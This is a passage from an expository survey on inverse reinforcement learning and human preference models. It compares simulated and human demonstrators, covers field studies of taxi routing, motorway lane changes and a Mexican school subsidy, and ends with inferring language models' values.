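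In Stanley and colleagues' fitted model, sensitivity to a stranger's payoff and to inequality grows more than proportionally as each increases, which breaks the exact tie. The comparison between the two aversions then depends on how each sensitivity grows as well as on how often people choose each option. Comparing the predictors' guesses with the choosers' decisions in each game would show whether the predictors were wrong about behaviour, whatever the motive behind it.

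## People given a goal by the experimenter, compared with simulated demonstrators

Stanley and colleagues' choosers had not been given a goal, so the researchers had to estimate what they wanted. Other researchers give people a goal by explaining how a task is scored, then let them practise and record them trying to do well. They then program a simulated agent to pursue the same score, and run the same algorithm on both sets of recordings. The Lunar Lander players studied by Reddy and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues had a goal of this kind.

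If an algorithm succeeds with the simulated agent and fails with people, the cause must be how people act or how the researchers recorded them. But the score is the right answer for a participant only if she adopted the goal she was given.

### Whether people follow the instructions

Participants may stop early or fail at the task. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of a person opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. In the door task, the score was highest when the door was fully open, but the person decided when the task was finished and may have stopped slightly too soon. Some hammering recordings scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect the person failed.

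Participants may also have goals of their own, such as finishing the session with little effort. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) paid 20 students $20 an hour to steer simulated vehicles and play air hockey with a robot arm. The students were asked to do their best, but were told that mistakes happen. The hourly rate gave them no financial reason to try harder.

Other participants adopt the goal but lack the skill to reach it. A player who crashes because she can't work the joystick still wants to land, so the assigned reward is right and only the behavioural model is wrong. A player who leaves the door nine-tenths open because that is enough to walk through has a different reward from the assigned one. Both lose points, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them adopted the goal.

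Experimenters can screen out people who misunderstand the task or don't pay attention. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rules of a delivery game, tested their comprehension and attention at the end, and removed the data of those who did badly. This makes it more credible that the remaining people pursued the assigned goal, but they probably resemble simulated agents more than the average person does.

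### Different winners for human and machine demonstrations

Most studies with this design test imitation. The algorithm learns to act from the recordings, and the researchers measure its score on the assigned task. An algorithm can imitate well without inferring what the demonstrator wanted, and adversarial imitation learning, the family of methods Orsini and colleagues studied, shows why.

In these methods, a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner receives a reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's, commonly $-\ln(1-D)$ or $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$. If the learner becomes a perfect imitator, the discriminator can't tell the two apart, so $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. The first reward is then 0.69 at every step and the second is 0, so neither contains any information about the demonstrator's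 goal.

Orsini and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. For the door and hammer tasks, they had demonstrations from both a person and a reinforcement learning agent, and the best design choices differed between the two.

| Design choice | Best with machine demonstrations | Best with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward form | $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
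| What the discriminator sees | States and actions | States only |
| Discriminator network | Larger, with faster learning | Smaller, with slower learning |
| Protection against memorising the demonstrations | Less important; spectral normalisation among the best | More important; a modified loss called PUGAIL did better |

A researcher who tuned a method on the machine demonstrations would therefore have made several wrong choices for the human ones. Orsini and colleagues concluded that machine demonstrations are not a good proxy for human ones, but noted that two tasks are too few for general conclusions.

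They explain the reward form in terms of time limits. The learner had to act for exactly 200 steps, but the person could stop whenever she liked and sometimes took longer, so the learner couldn't reproduce her behaviour exactly. With an ideal discriminator, the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ makes the learner minimise a KL divergence, which is infinite if the learner ever goes where the person never went. The other form makes it minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the learner spends 1% of its time somewhere the person never went, and otherwise matches her, the KL divergence is infinite but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0035.

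If that explanation is right, some of the difference between human and machine data came from the stop button rather than human psychology. A simulated demonstrator that could stop early might have favoured the same reward form as the person.

Ranking methods by performance can also penalise components meant to recover a reward. The form $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which adds two components to the discriminator so that the learned reward will transfer to new environments. In Orsini and colleagues' tests, one component made little difference to performance and the other significantly reduced it, mainly because it worked badly with one of the learning algorithms. They point out that these components were not designed to improve performance.

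### Noise added by formula

Simulated demonstrators usually make mistakes according to a formula. Sagheb and Losey compared three formulas with the errors of their 20 participants. The first two added noise to the simulated driver's best action. The noise was either uniform, meaning equally likely to take any value in a range, or Gaussian, meaning small errors are more common than large ones. Under the third formula, ε-greedy, the driver usually took exactly the best action but occasionally made a random error.

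The researchers were testing their own method, Counter-BC. Ordinary behavioural cloning trains a robot to copy each recorded action. Counter-BC allows that the person may have meant any action within a distance Δ of the one she took, and searches for the most consistent policy within those limits. When Δ = 0, Counter-BC is the same as ordinary cloning. When Δ is too large, Counter-BC smooths away real features of the task and can do worse than ordinary cloning.

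Counter-BC did best with the human demonstrations and with simulated demonstrations that had uniform or Gaussian noise. BCND sometimes beat it when the noise was ε-greedy, because BCND favours the demonstrator's most common action, which is the best action under ε-greedy noise. A researcher who had simulated only ε-greedy drivers might therefore have recommended BCND, even though it did worse than Counter-BC with people.

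Sagheb and Losey compared average scores to check whether the simulated drivers resembled people. In crossing an intersection, people averaged 12.3 and the simulated drivers 13.1. In balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 30.3 for people and 26.6 for the simulation. Sagheb and Losey rightly don't claim that similar averages mean the errors have a similar structure. Suppose the correct steering angle is 0. One driver is always off by 0.1, to the left or right at random. Another is exactly right 99% of the time and off by 1 otherwise. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but copying the most common action gives the right angle only for the second driver.

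All three formulas also produce errors that average out. If the noise in each demonstration has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 demonstrations is typically off by only 0.05, but if everybody overshoots by 0.2, the average is still off by 0.2 however many people take part. Sagheb and Losey give overshooting as an example of human error, but none of their formulas generates it. The results with people agreed with those from the first two formulas, so these formulas were realistic enough to identify the best of the methods tested. They might not be realistic enough to compare methods that differ in how they handle overshooting.

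The same 20 people also taught a real robot arm to hit an air hockey puck. Over 50 rounds of training and testing per method, the robot hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with any of three other methods. One of those methods did not differ significantly from Counter-BC in distance travelled per hit, because the robot trained with it stayed near its starting position and often missed.

Counter-BC pools the recordings of all its teachers and assumes that they had the same goal. In this study they did, because Sagheb and Losey assigned it. The researchers warn that if teachers had different goals, the method would probably learn only one of them. A test in which everyone is assigned the same goal can't reveal that weakness, which matters for anyone learning from people who chose their own goals.

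### Demonstrations that are good enough

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, that people facing a hard task settle for an acceptable result rather than look for the best one. A novice who lands a spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content with that landing, but an observer who assumes she was nearly optimal will conclude that she prefers slow, jerky landings.

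Their method needs a list of costs, such as distance from the pad and speed of rotation, that everyone would like to keep low. It measures how far an imitator is from beating a demonstration on every cost by a margin:

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k-\tilde f_k)+1\big).$$

Here $f_k$ is the imitator's cost of type $k$, $\tilde f_k$ is the demonstrator's, and $1/\alpha_k$ is the required margin. If $\alpha_k$ is 5 for both costs, the margin is 0.2. When the demonstrator lands 0.5 from the pad and the imitator lands 0.3 from it, the distance cost adds nothing to the sum. If the imitator's rotation is 0.1 and the demonstrator's is 0.2, the improvement is less than the margin, so the rotation cost adds 0.5.

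If an imitator does better than the demonstrator on every measure, its behaviour is better by her standards, whatever weights she gives the measures. The method therefore doesn't have to learn the weights, which is convenient for building an autopilot. But this also means that a good landing by the autopilot is no evidence of whether the pilot cared more about distance or rotation.

The researchers tested five versions of the method and five older methods on Lunar Lander. The synthetic demonstrations came from a deliberately mediocre simulated pilot, and the human ones came from non-expert players using a game controller. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

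| Source of the landing | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrators themselves | 113 | 173 |
| Behavioural cloning | 164 | −75 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 256 | −254 |
| AIRL | −416 | −197 |
| T-REX (reward learned from ranked demonstrations) | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX, given the list of costs | 195 | −310 |
| Satisficing, trained by flying | 268 | 193 |
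| Satisficing, trained from recordings only | 268 | −25 |
| Satisficing, fixed excerpts | 268 | 6 |
| Satisficing, selected excerpts | 266 | −76 |
| Satisficing, costs learned from rankings | −269 | −487 |

People scored higher than the simulated pilot, but nine of the ten methods learned less from people than from the pilot. Only one method did better than the human players it learned from.

Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.75, so the synthetic results partly predicted the human ones. Among the five older methods it is −0.1, though this figure is very imprecise because there were so few methods and training runs. Someone choosing among these five on the synthetic results would have picked GAIL, which came third with human data. The synthetic test was also too easy to separate four of the satisficing methods, which scored between 266 and 268.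 With human demonstrations, the same four scored between −76 and 193.

Human demonstrations can be easier to learn from than scripted ones. Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDemo-RL*, trained the same robot control model on 50 successful demonstrations per task, either from people operating a simulated arm or from a scripted controller that knew the exact position of every object. Across 29 tasks, the model succeeded 97.7% of the time when trained on human demonstrations and 56.7% when trained on scripted ones.

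The most visible differences were that the scripted movements were jerkier than people's and more often hit the limits of the controls. For one set of ten tasks, Kingetsu and colleagues regenerated the demonstrations with speed and rotation limited to human levels. The movements no longer hit the limits and lost much of their jerkiness, but success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, closing about 12% of the gap to the 97.8% achieved with human demonstrations.

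### Judging clips of behaviour

People can also reveal a goal by judging behaviour. A researcher shows someone pairs of short clips of an agent, asks which clip in each pair is better, and infers a reward function from the answers. Developers use a version of this method to train large language models. The researcher again needs a behavioural model, this time of how people compare clips.

The usual model applies the softmax rule to the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. They call this its regret:

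$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*$ is the optimal value of a state, so each term is how much worse the action shown is than the best one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that people are indifferent between them. The first clip has a regret of 0. In the second, each step adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for retracing it, for a total of 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

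An observer who assumes the wrong one of these models will infer the wrong reward. With no discounting and certain outcomes, the negative regret of a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. If people judge by regret, an observer who assumes they add up rewards will mistake this quantity for the reward. It is the true reward plus a shaping term with $V^*$ as the potential. In the example, the observer infers that a step towards the goal gives 0 and a step away gives −2. If the goal then moves to the other side of the map, an agent that follows this inferred reward will still head for the old location.

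#### What each kind of comparison can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best, while those based on summed reward may not. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but in the example it changes each step's reward from −1 to +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

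Another of their examples is a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 units. It is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who prefers the clip with the higher sum will rank winning above not gambling, and not gambling above losing, whichever the prize is. A rater who judges by regret will rank both winning and losing above not gambling if the prize is 11, because the gamble was worth taking.

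In simulation, each model learned from comparisons it had generated, and the regret model produced better policies. This showed which kind of comparison would be more useful, but not which kind people make, so Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game with known rewards. Players gained 50 units for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and had small gains and losses for coins, roadblocks and rough roads. The regret model predicted their choices between clips of the game better, and the reward functions inferred with it led to better policies.

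The ambiguity about adding a constant also mattered in practice. Without a correction for it, the summed-reward model did extremely badly in games that end at a goal, with both simulated and human raters. Both results agree with the theory.

People can judge by regret only if they know the best action. Knox and colleagues' participants had learned the game and could see the whole map. Someone rating clips of an unfamiliar task may measure regret against a mistaken idea of the best action, and an observer would then have to allow for that false belief.

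#### Simulated raters

B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, tests reward-learning methods on imperfect simulated raters. Some sometimes answer at random, some give more weight to the end of a clip, and some skip a pair or call it a tie. These are plausible human failings, but all the raters judge clips by the rewards inside them and ignore where the agent could have gone instead. A method that adds up rewards could therefore do well with all of these raters and still misinterpret the choices of the people in Knox and colleagues' study.

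#### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the raters' choices instead of the model. In their first experiment, 124 people compared clips from the delivery game. Some saw each clip's summed reward, some saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw them, people's choices moved significantly towards the model based on the number they were shown.

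This doesn't work outside the laboratory, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the observer is trying to infer. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore taught two groups of ten people to work out the quantities themselves, one quantity per group, and compared them with ten untrained controls. Both kinds of training made people's answers fit the intended model better. Training in regret also led to better inferred rewards, but training in summed reward led to comparatively poor ones. Answers based on summed reward may contain less information about the best policy, as Knox and colleagues' proofs suggest.

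In the third experiment, which is closer to practical use, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then compared clips from a different game with different rewards. The choices of those trained to use summed reward still moved towards that model, but the choices of those trained to use regret did not. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game tired them out. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, but the same difficulty may arise there.

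Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that rewording the question shifted people's answers in some settings. How people compare clips therefore depends partly on the screen display and instructions, so a simulated rater that matches people in one study may not match the same people in another.

### When a ranking carried over

Counter-BC, the satisficing method trained by flying, and the regret model all outperformed the alternatives, both on synthetic data and with people. The researchers who proposed each method also tested it. A method that outperformed the alternatives in simulation but not with people would have been harder to publish, so these results probably overstate how often rankings from simulation hold for people. Orsini and colleagues compared design choices across a family of methods and found that several of the best choices in simulation were not the best with people.

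The simulated rankings held up with people when the simulation matched the human test on whatever made the methods perform differently. The same method did best with uniform noise as with people because the best action was not reliably the most common one in either case. The correction for an added constant mattered for both simulated and human raters because both played games that end at a goal. The ranking changed when the simulation left out something that the methods handled differently, such as a demonstrator's ability to stop early.

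It is hard to know in advance which features of human behaviour will matter. Even using simulations only to eliminate the weakest methods is unsafe. AIRL came last of the ten methods with the synthetic pilot, so a researcher would reasonably have dropped it, but it came second among the five older methods with human players.

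## Behaviour outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not assign the goals behind people's choices, such as which street a taxi driver takes or whether parents send a child to school. They therefore check an inferred reward mainly through held-out prediction and transfer tests. But they can observe behaviour with real time and money at stake, habits formed over years, and far more variety than an experimenter could arrange.

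### Predicting routes

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to fit a single reward function for all the drivers. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles of interstate on a route and the number of hard left turns. They then used this function to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

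On average, the predicted and actual routes shared 78.8% of their distance. This seems to be the "nearly 80%" that Rawat and Rust report, though it is a share of distance, not of routes. A rule that always picks the fastest route, judging by the speed of each road, matched 72.4% of the distance. Predictions from the inferred reward matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route rule. So the inference improved the predictions, but the routes were already fairly predictable because drivers tend to take fast roads.

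The test trips came from the same drivers, city and weeks as the training trips, so the result concerns prediction in unchanged conditions. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a driver's exact weights an ill-posed problem. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret as preferences. For example, the model adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may dislike junctions, or they may just lose time at them that the speed data missed. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also tested prediction, using the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and final destination.

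In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a network of 200 million road segments. They split two weeks of trips by date, fitting their models to 110 million trips and testing them on another 10 million. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole route exactly.

Worldwide, routes chosen using the inferred reward matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This is a relative improvement of about 16%. The paper's headline figure is an improvement of 16–24% "at a global scale", but the 24% is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers in nine urban areas, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them.

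| How the route was predicted | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| IRL, neural network plus a separate number for every road segment | 50.3% |

More than half of the gain over the hand-tuned penalties came from the separate numbers for individual stretches of street, which account for nearly all of the worldwide model's 360 million parameters. An observer can learn from such a number only that drivers use that stretch more or less than its features would suggest, whereas a weight on unpaved roads could describe a general preference that can be tested in another city.

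The trips also barely distinguished between theories of how people choose. With the largest reward model, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of car trips in the nine areas, maximum-entropy IRL 50.1%, and Barnes and colleagues' own method 50.3%. Their method assumes that drivers weigh up many possible routes for the next few segments and then follow the best one. They suggest that people may plan this way, but an advantage of 0.2 percentage points over maximum-entropy IRL is weak evidence that they do.

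They also used the reward learned in one region to predict routes in another. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to local preferences. That may be right, but the same feature can also have different effects in different places. An unpaved road may be a minor nuisance in one country and impassable after rain in another, so drivers with identical preferences would treat it differently.

All the trips also came from people using the app's turn-by-turn navigation. Some of them presumably took a route because the app suggested it, so the model may have partly learned the app's earlier choices. The researchers removed trips with loops and unusually long ones, which improves the data but may also remove trips by people who like a scenic drive. They acknowledge that the model will inevitably learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

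### A blocked road

In Spokane, the map marked a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. Drivers had to go another way, but Barnes and colleagues' model accounted for this by giving the stretch a large negative reward, as if drivers preferred to avoid it.

Suppose posts block a direct route. Of 1,000 recorded trips, 999 take a detour, and a GPS error makes the other appear to go through the posts. A softmax model with β = 1 that treats both routes as open infers that the direct route is worth 6.9 units less than the detour, and it predicts trips accurately while the posts are in place. If drivers actually value the direct route 2 units more than the detour, 88% of them will take it once the city removes the posts, but the model will still predict 1 in 1,000.

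An observer who knew about the posts could remove the option from the model, but records of behaviour rarely list the options a person had. Drivers who had never heard of a shortcut, or who wrongly believed it was closed, would leave the same record as drivers who disliked it. An assistant should tell the first group about the shortcut and correct the second group's mistake, but leave the third alone. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which options are open and can tell participants about them.

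Field data can also correct an observer's false beliefs about the options. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a reward for it that offset the map's penalty.

### When people can always leave

A reader of serial fiction can always stop reading. As the second section described, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues sets the value of stopping at zero to fix the scale of the reward. The study observes whether people carry on reading, so its estimates measure how much better a chapter is than stopping.

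*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* considers zero a reasonable value for an outside option of this kind. But a researcher cannot look up a price for leaving a story, as they could for replacing the engine, the action with the known payoff in Rust's bus study (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*).

This matters if the story changes what leaving is worth. Suppose 73% of readers go on after an ordinary chapter and 88% go on after a cliffhanger. With β = 1, and looking only one chapter ahead, reading on is worth 1 unit more than leaving in the first case and 2 units more in the second. If leaving is always worth zero, readers value the chapter after a cliffhanger twice as much as the chapter after an ordinary one. But the same percentages could also arise if both chapters are worth 1 and leaving after a cliffhanger is worth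 −1, because not knowing what happens is annoying.

Both accounts predict the same number of readers for every chapter, but they differ on whether cliffhangers are good for readers. Measured by the smoothed value from the first section, a cliffhanger raises the value of the reader's situation from 1.31 to 2.13 on the first account and lowers it from 1.31 to 1.13 on the second.

### A driver model that crashed

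A route model can be useful even if it is wrong about what drivers want. The same error is more dangerous in a self-driving car that has to anticipate other drivers. Some proposed control systems, called interaction-aware controllers, predict how nearby drivers will respond to the car's movements, and several use a reward function learned by IRL. Developers had tested these controllers in simulated traffic, or with people playing something like a top-down video game.

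Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, checked one such model against real traffic. They rebuilt it from a controller that Dorsa Sadigh and others published in 2018. In the model, a driver wants to hold a preferred speed, keep to the centre of the lane, stay on the road and keep away from other vehicles. The form of these four terms is fixed, and IRL infers the weight a particular driver gives each.

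The data came from drones filming German motorways, so the drivers did not know anyone was recording them. Siebinga and colleagues selected all 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the model has no term for obeying that rule.

The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, and the fitting failed for 2,302 of them (41%), probably because they had taken each driver's preferred speed to be the highest speed recorded for that vehicle. In almost all the failed cases, the algorithm was moving towards weights that rewarded the driver for departing from this speed, so many drivers evidently weren't trying to hold it.

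For the other 3,279, the researchers put a simulated driver with the inferred weights into the same scene as the original driver. This test was unusually easy, because the weights had been inferred from that same scene and the simulated driver was given the exact future movements of all the vehicles around it.

| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 40.2% |
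| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

None of the real drivers in the sample crashed or left the road. Counting the failed fits, the model reproduced the lane change in only 24% of the original cases. When it did change lane, it did so dangerously late. At the moment of crossing, its closing speed would have led to a collision with the vehicle ahead in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for people.

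#### Why it failed

Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of the simulated drives and found two main causes. One was that the model planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. A person may squeeze into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a lorry further on. That move brings no benefit within 0.2 seconds, so no set of weights can make it a good plan.

The other cause was how the model represented collision risk. It penalised drivers for being near another vehicle, regardless of either vehicle's speed. A person who moves left just behind another car enters the penalised area, even if the manoeuvre is safe. The algorithm can explain this only by inferring that the driver places little weight on keeping away from other vehicles. The simulated driver then stays in the right lane, because moving left still carries a small penalty, and runs into the vehicle in front, because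 the penalty for getting close to it is also small.

So the inference made a poor reward function worse. Siebinga and colleagues point out that with sensible hand-chosen weights, the same function would be expected mainly to mistime lane changes. Fitting the weights to a careful driver instead produced a model that drove recklessly, and the resulting crash revealed the misspecification problem described in the third section.

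Scoring predictions by their average distance from the real driver's position, a common method, could have hidden the failure. A simulated car that drifts slightly too far sideways and hits its neighbour may be less than a metre from where the real driver was, so the measured error would be small. Siebinga and colleagues avoided this by checking which manoeuvre the model made before checking how it made it.

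The study doesn't show that IRL must fail in traffic. The researchers kept the original controller's number of planning steps but took the length of each step from the video. This made the planning horizon very short, and they did not test a longer one. Their fitting procedure also assumed that drivers control their speed directly, whereas the simulated drivers controlled their acceleration, and this mismatch may have contributed to the failure. The researchers expect more data from each driver to help only slightly, and they recommend replacing distance with measures that drivers are known to respond to, such as the time left before a collision.

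### Forecasting a school subsidy

Siebinga and colleagues could show that a model was wrong without changing anything in the world. A transfer test does need a change, and randomised policy experiments provide a particularly good one. The researcher can fit a model to people who are not subject to the policy, forecast how it would affect them, and compare the forecast with what happened to similar people who were subject to it.

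Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tested a model of behaviour using an experiment on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 rural villages to receive the payments and kept the other 186 as controls. The payments averaged about $55 a month, a quarter of a typical participating family's income, and more than three quarters of the money was for schooling.

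#### Wages in place of subsidies

No family in the data used for fitting had ever received the subsidy, and state schools charged no fees, so nobody could observe directly how families responded to the price of school. Todd and Wolpin relied on the fact that a child at school gives up a wage. In a simplified version of their model, a child could earn $w$, and parents value schooling at α plus a random amount ε, which has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They send the child to school if α + ε is greater than $w$, which happens with probability

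$$P(\text{school}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-\alpha}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of $b$ for attending replaces $w$ with $w-b$. Suppose α is 100 pesos a week and σ is 50. A child who could earn 120 attends with probability 34%. A subsidy of 30 raises this to 58%, the same as for an unsubsidised child who could earn only 90. If children's wages vary enough, a researcher can therefore learn α and σ from unsubsidised families and calculate the effect of a subsidy that nobody has yet paid.

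In the full model, parents decided each year whether to have another child, and whether each child between 6 and 15 would go to school, work (from age 12) or stay at home, taking into account how these decisions would affect the family later. Todd and Wolpin also allowed for three types of household, which differed in how much they valued schooling and in what they could earn. They fitted the model to data on 1,362 households in control villages and 1,949 households in the other villages, using only data from before the payments began for the latter.

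#### Predicted and actual effects

In the experiment, the subsidy raised enrolment mainly among children aged 12 to 15, by similar amounts for girls and boys. Todd and Wolpin report that their model's predictions were close to the experimental results. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), used the same test.

The model was less accurate on some of the data used to fit it. It underestimated attendance by about 5% among children who had not fallen behind at school. It also overestimated the fall in attendance at the end of primary school, predicting a drop of 11.8% for boys between the ages of 11 and 12 when the real drop was 9.2%. Its predicted wages for working children were about 10% too high for boys and 28% too high for girls.

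The errors about wages matter because the researchers used the effect of wages to predict the effect of the subsidy. Most children did not work, so the researchers had to infer what they could have earned. They estimated that the average wage on offer was about a third of the average wage that working children received. An error in that estimate would also distort the predicted response to a subsidy, unless another error offset it. The accurate forecast is some evidence that the combined error was small for the subsidy that Mexico paid.

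Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain why this kind of test is stronger than an ordinary held-out sample. Economists usually revise a model until it fits, so a good fit partly reflects those revisions. Todd and Wolpin did this too when they chose the form of the parents' reward function. But they could not tune the model to match how people responded to a subsidy if the fitting data contained no subsidy. The villages that received the money were chosen at random, so the two groups should have had similar unobserved preferences and circumstances, and a bad forecast would have pointed to a fault in the model.

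The comparison requires that control families were not already changing their behaviour in the hope of joining the programme later. Todd and Wolpin looked for signs of this by comparing the model's fit in 1997, before the programme began, with its fit in 1998. The model fitted both years about equally well.

#### What the test leaves open

Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that every part of the reward function is a preference. Only about a quarter of the villages had a junior secondary school, and the others were on average about 3 kilometres from the nearest one. The model treats this distance as something parents dislike. Todd and Wolpin note that they had no data on the monetary costs of attendance, so they could not distinguish them from psychological costs. In the model, a family that cannot afford the bus fare looks the same as one that doesn't want its daughter to travel. A cash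 subsidy might raise attendance in both families by the same amount, so the experiment would not reveal the difference. A free bus would reveal it, because it would help only the family that lacked the fare.

Todd and Wolpin also simulated policies that Mexico had not tried, including a doubled subsidy, a bonus for graduating and an income grant that did not require school attendance. They found a payment schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. These forecasts are more useful to a government than a repeat of the original experiment, but nobody had tested them. The experiment supports the forecast for a somewhat larger subsidy better than the one for an unconditional grant, because the grant would change families' incomes without changing what they lose by sending a child to school.

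Other researchers have tested models against policy changes, with mixed results. Todd and Wolpin credit David Wise with the first test of this design, in 1985, when he fitted a model of housing demand to the control group of a rent-subsidy experiment. In 1992, Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and Wise forecast how many older workers would leave a firm that offered them a bonus to retire, using data from before the offer. A model in which workers planned ahead did better than a purely statistical one. Models of labour supply did less well in the American income-support experiments of the 1970s. They generally implied that people's hours of work responded somewhat more to taxes than the experiments found, though the experiments also had problems.

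Researchers can also use the treated group to build the model instead of testing it. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, fitted a different model to PROGRESA villages with and without the payments. They therefore did not need Todd and Wolpin's assumption that a peso of subsidy affects the schooling decision exactly as much as a peso of a child's wages. Parents might well treat the two differently, for instance if they regard the subsidy as money meant for the child. But because the researchers had used the response to the subsidy to estimate the model, they could not also use that response to test it independently.

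## Language models as test subjects and as substitutes for people

Researchers can instruct a large language model to care about something, run identical copies of it, and start each run from a blank conversation so that practice and boredom don't build up. They could do none of this with Pittsburgh's taxi drivers. This makes a language model almost as convenient to test as a synthetic agent, but nobody wrote its reward function. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to produce responses that scored well, and no code states what it now values, if anything. An observer has to infer that from its choices, as with a person.

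Some researchers want to know a language model's own preferences. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) gives one reason: the reward developers use in training is often opaque, and IRL may help reconstruct it. Other researchers use language models in place of human participants.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further, to earn a reward, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, the new probability of each response is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/κ), where κ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model answers a provocation politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, and the fine-tuned model does the reverse. The odds of a polite answer have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so the training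 reward for politeness exceeded that for rudeness by κ ln 16, or 2.77κ. An observer who saw only the fine-tuned model would estimate the difference as κ ln 4, or 1.39κ, which is half the true value, because they would not account for the original model's tendency to be rude. This comparison can't be made for a person, because there is no copy of her from before she acquired her tastes.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. They paired its responses with the original model's responses to the same prompts, treated the fine-tuned model's response as the preferred one, and inferred a posterior over reward functions. The posterior narrowed as they added data. Training the original model on the inferred reward reduced its toxicity about as much as training it on the classifier's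 scores.

The second result is more persuasive than the first, because a posterior can narrow around a wrong answer if the behavioural model is wrong. Still, many different rewards could make a model less toxic. The known answer is the reward used in training, but the model may have learned something slightly different, such as avoiding particular words.

### Preferences and faults in three games

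Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three models, each with about 30 billion parameters, play three games with a scripted partner. Each game lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In one game they contributed tokens to a common fund. In another they could lose tokens if their joint contributions fell below a threshold, and in the third they chose how heavily to exploit a shared resource that could collapse. Their choices also changed an environmental score that earned nobody any money. The prompt included the partner's rule, so the researchers did not have to infer the model's beliefs about the partner.

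They assumed that a model values the final outcome at

$$U = w_m\,[(1-a)X + aY] - w_q\,|X-Y| + w_e E,$$

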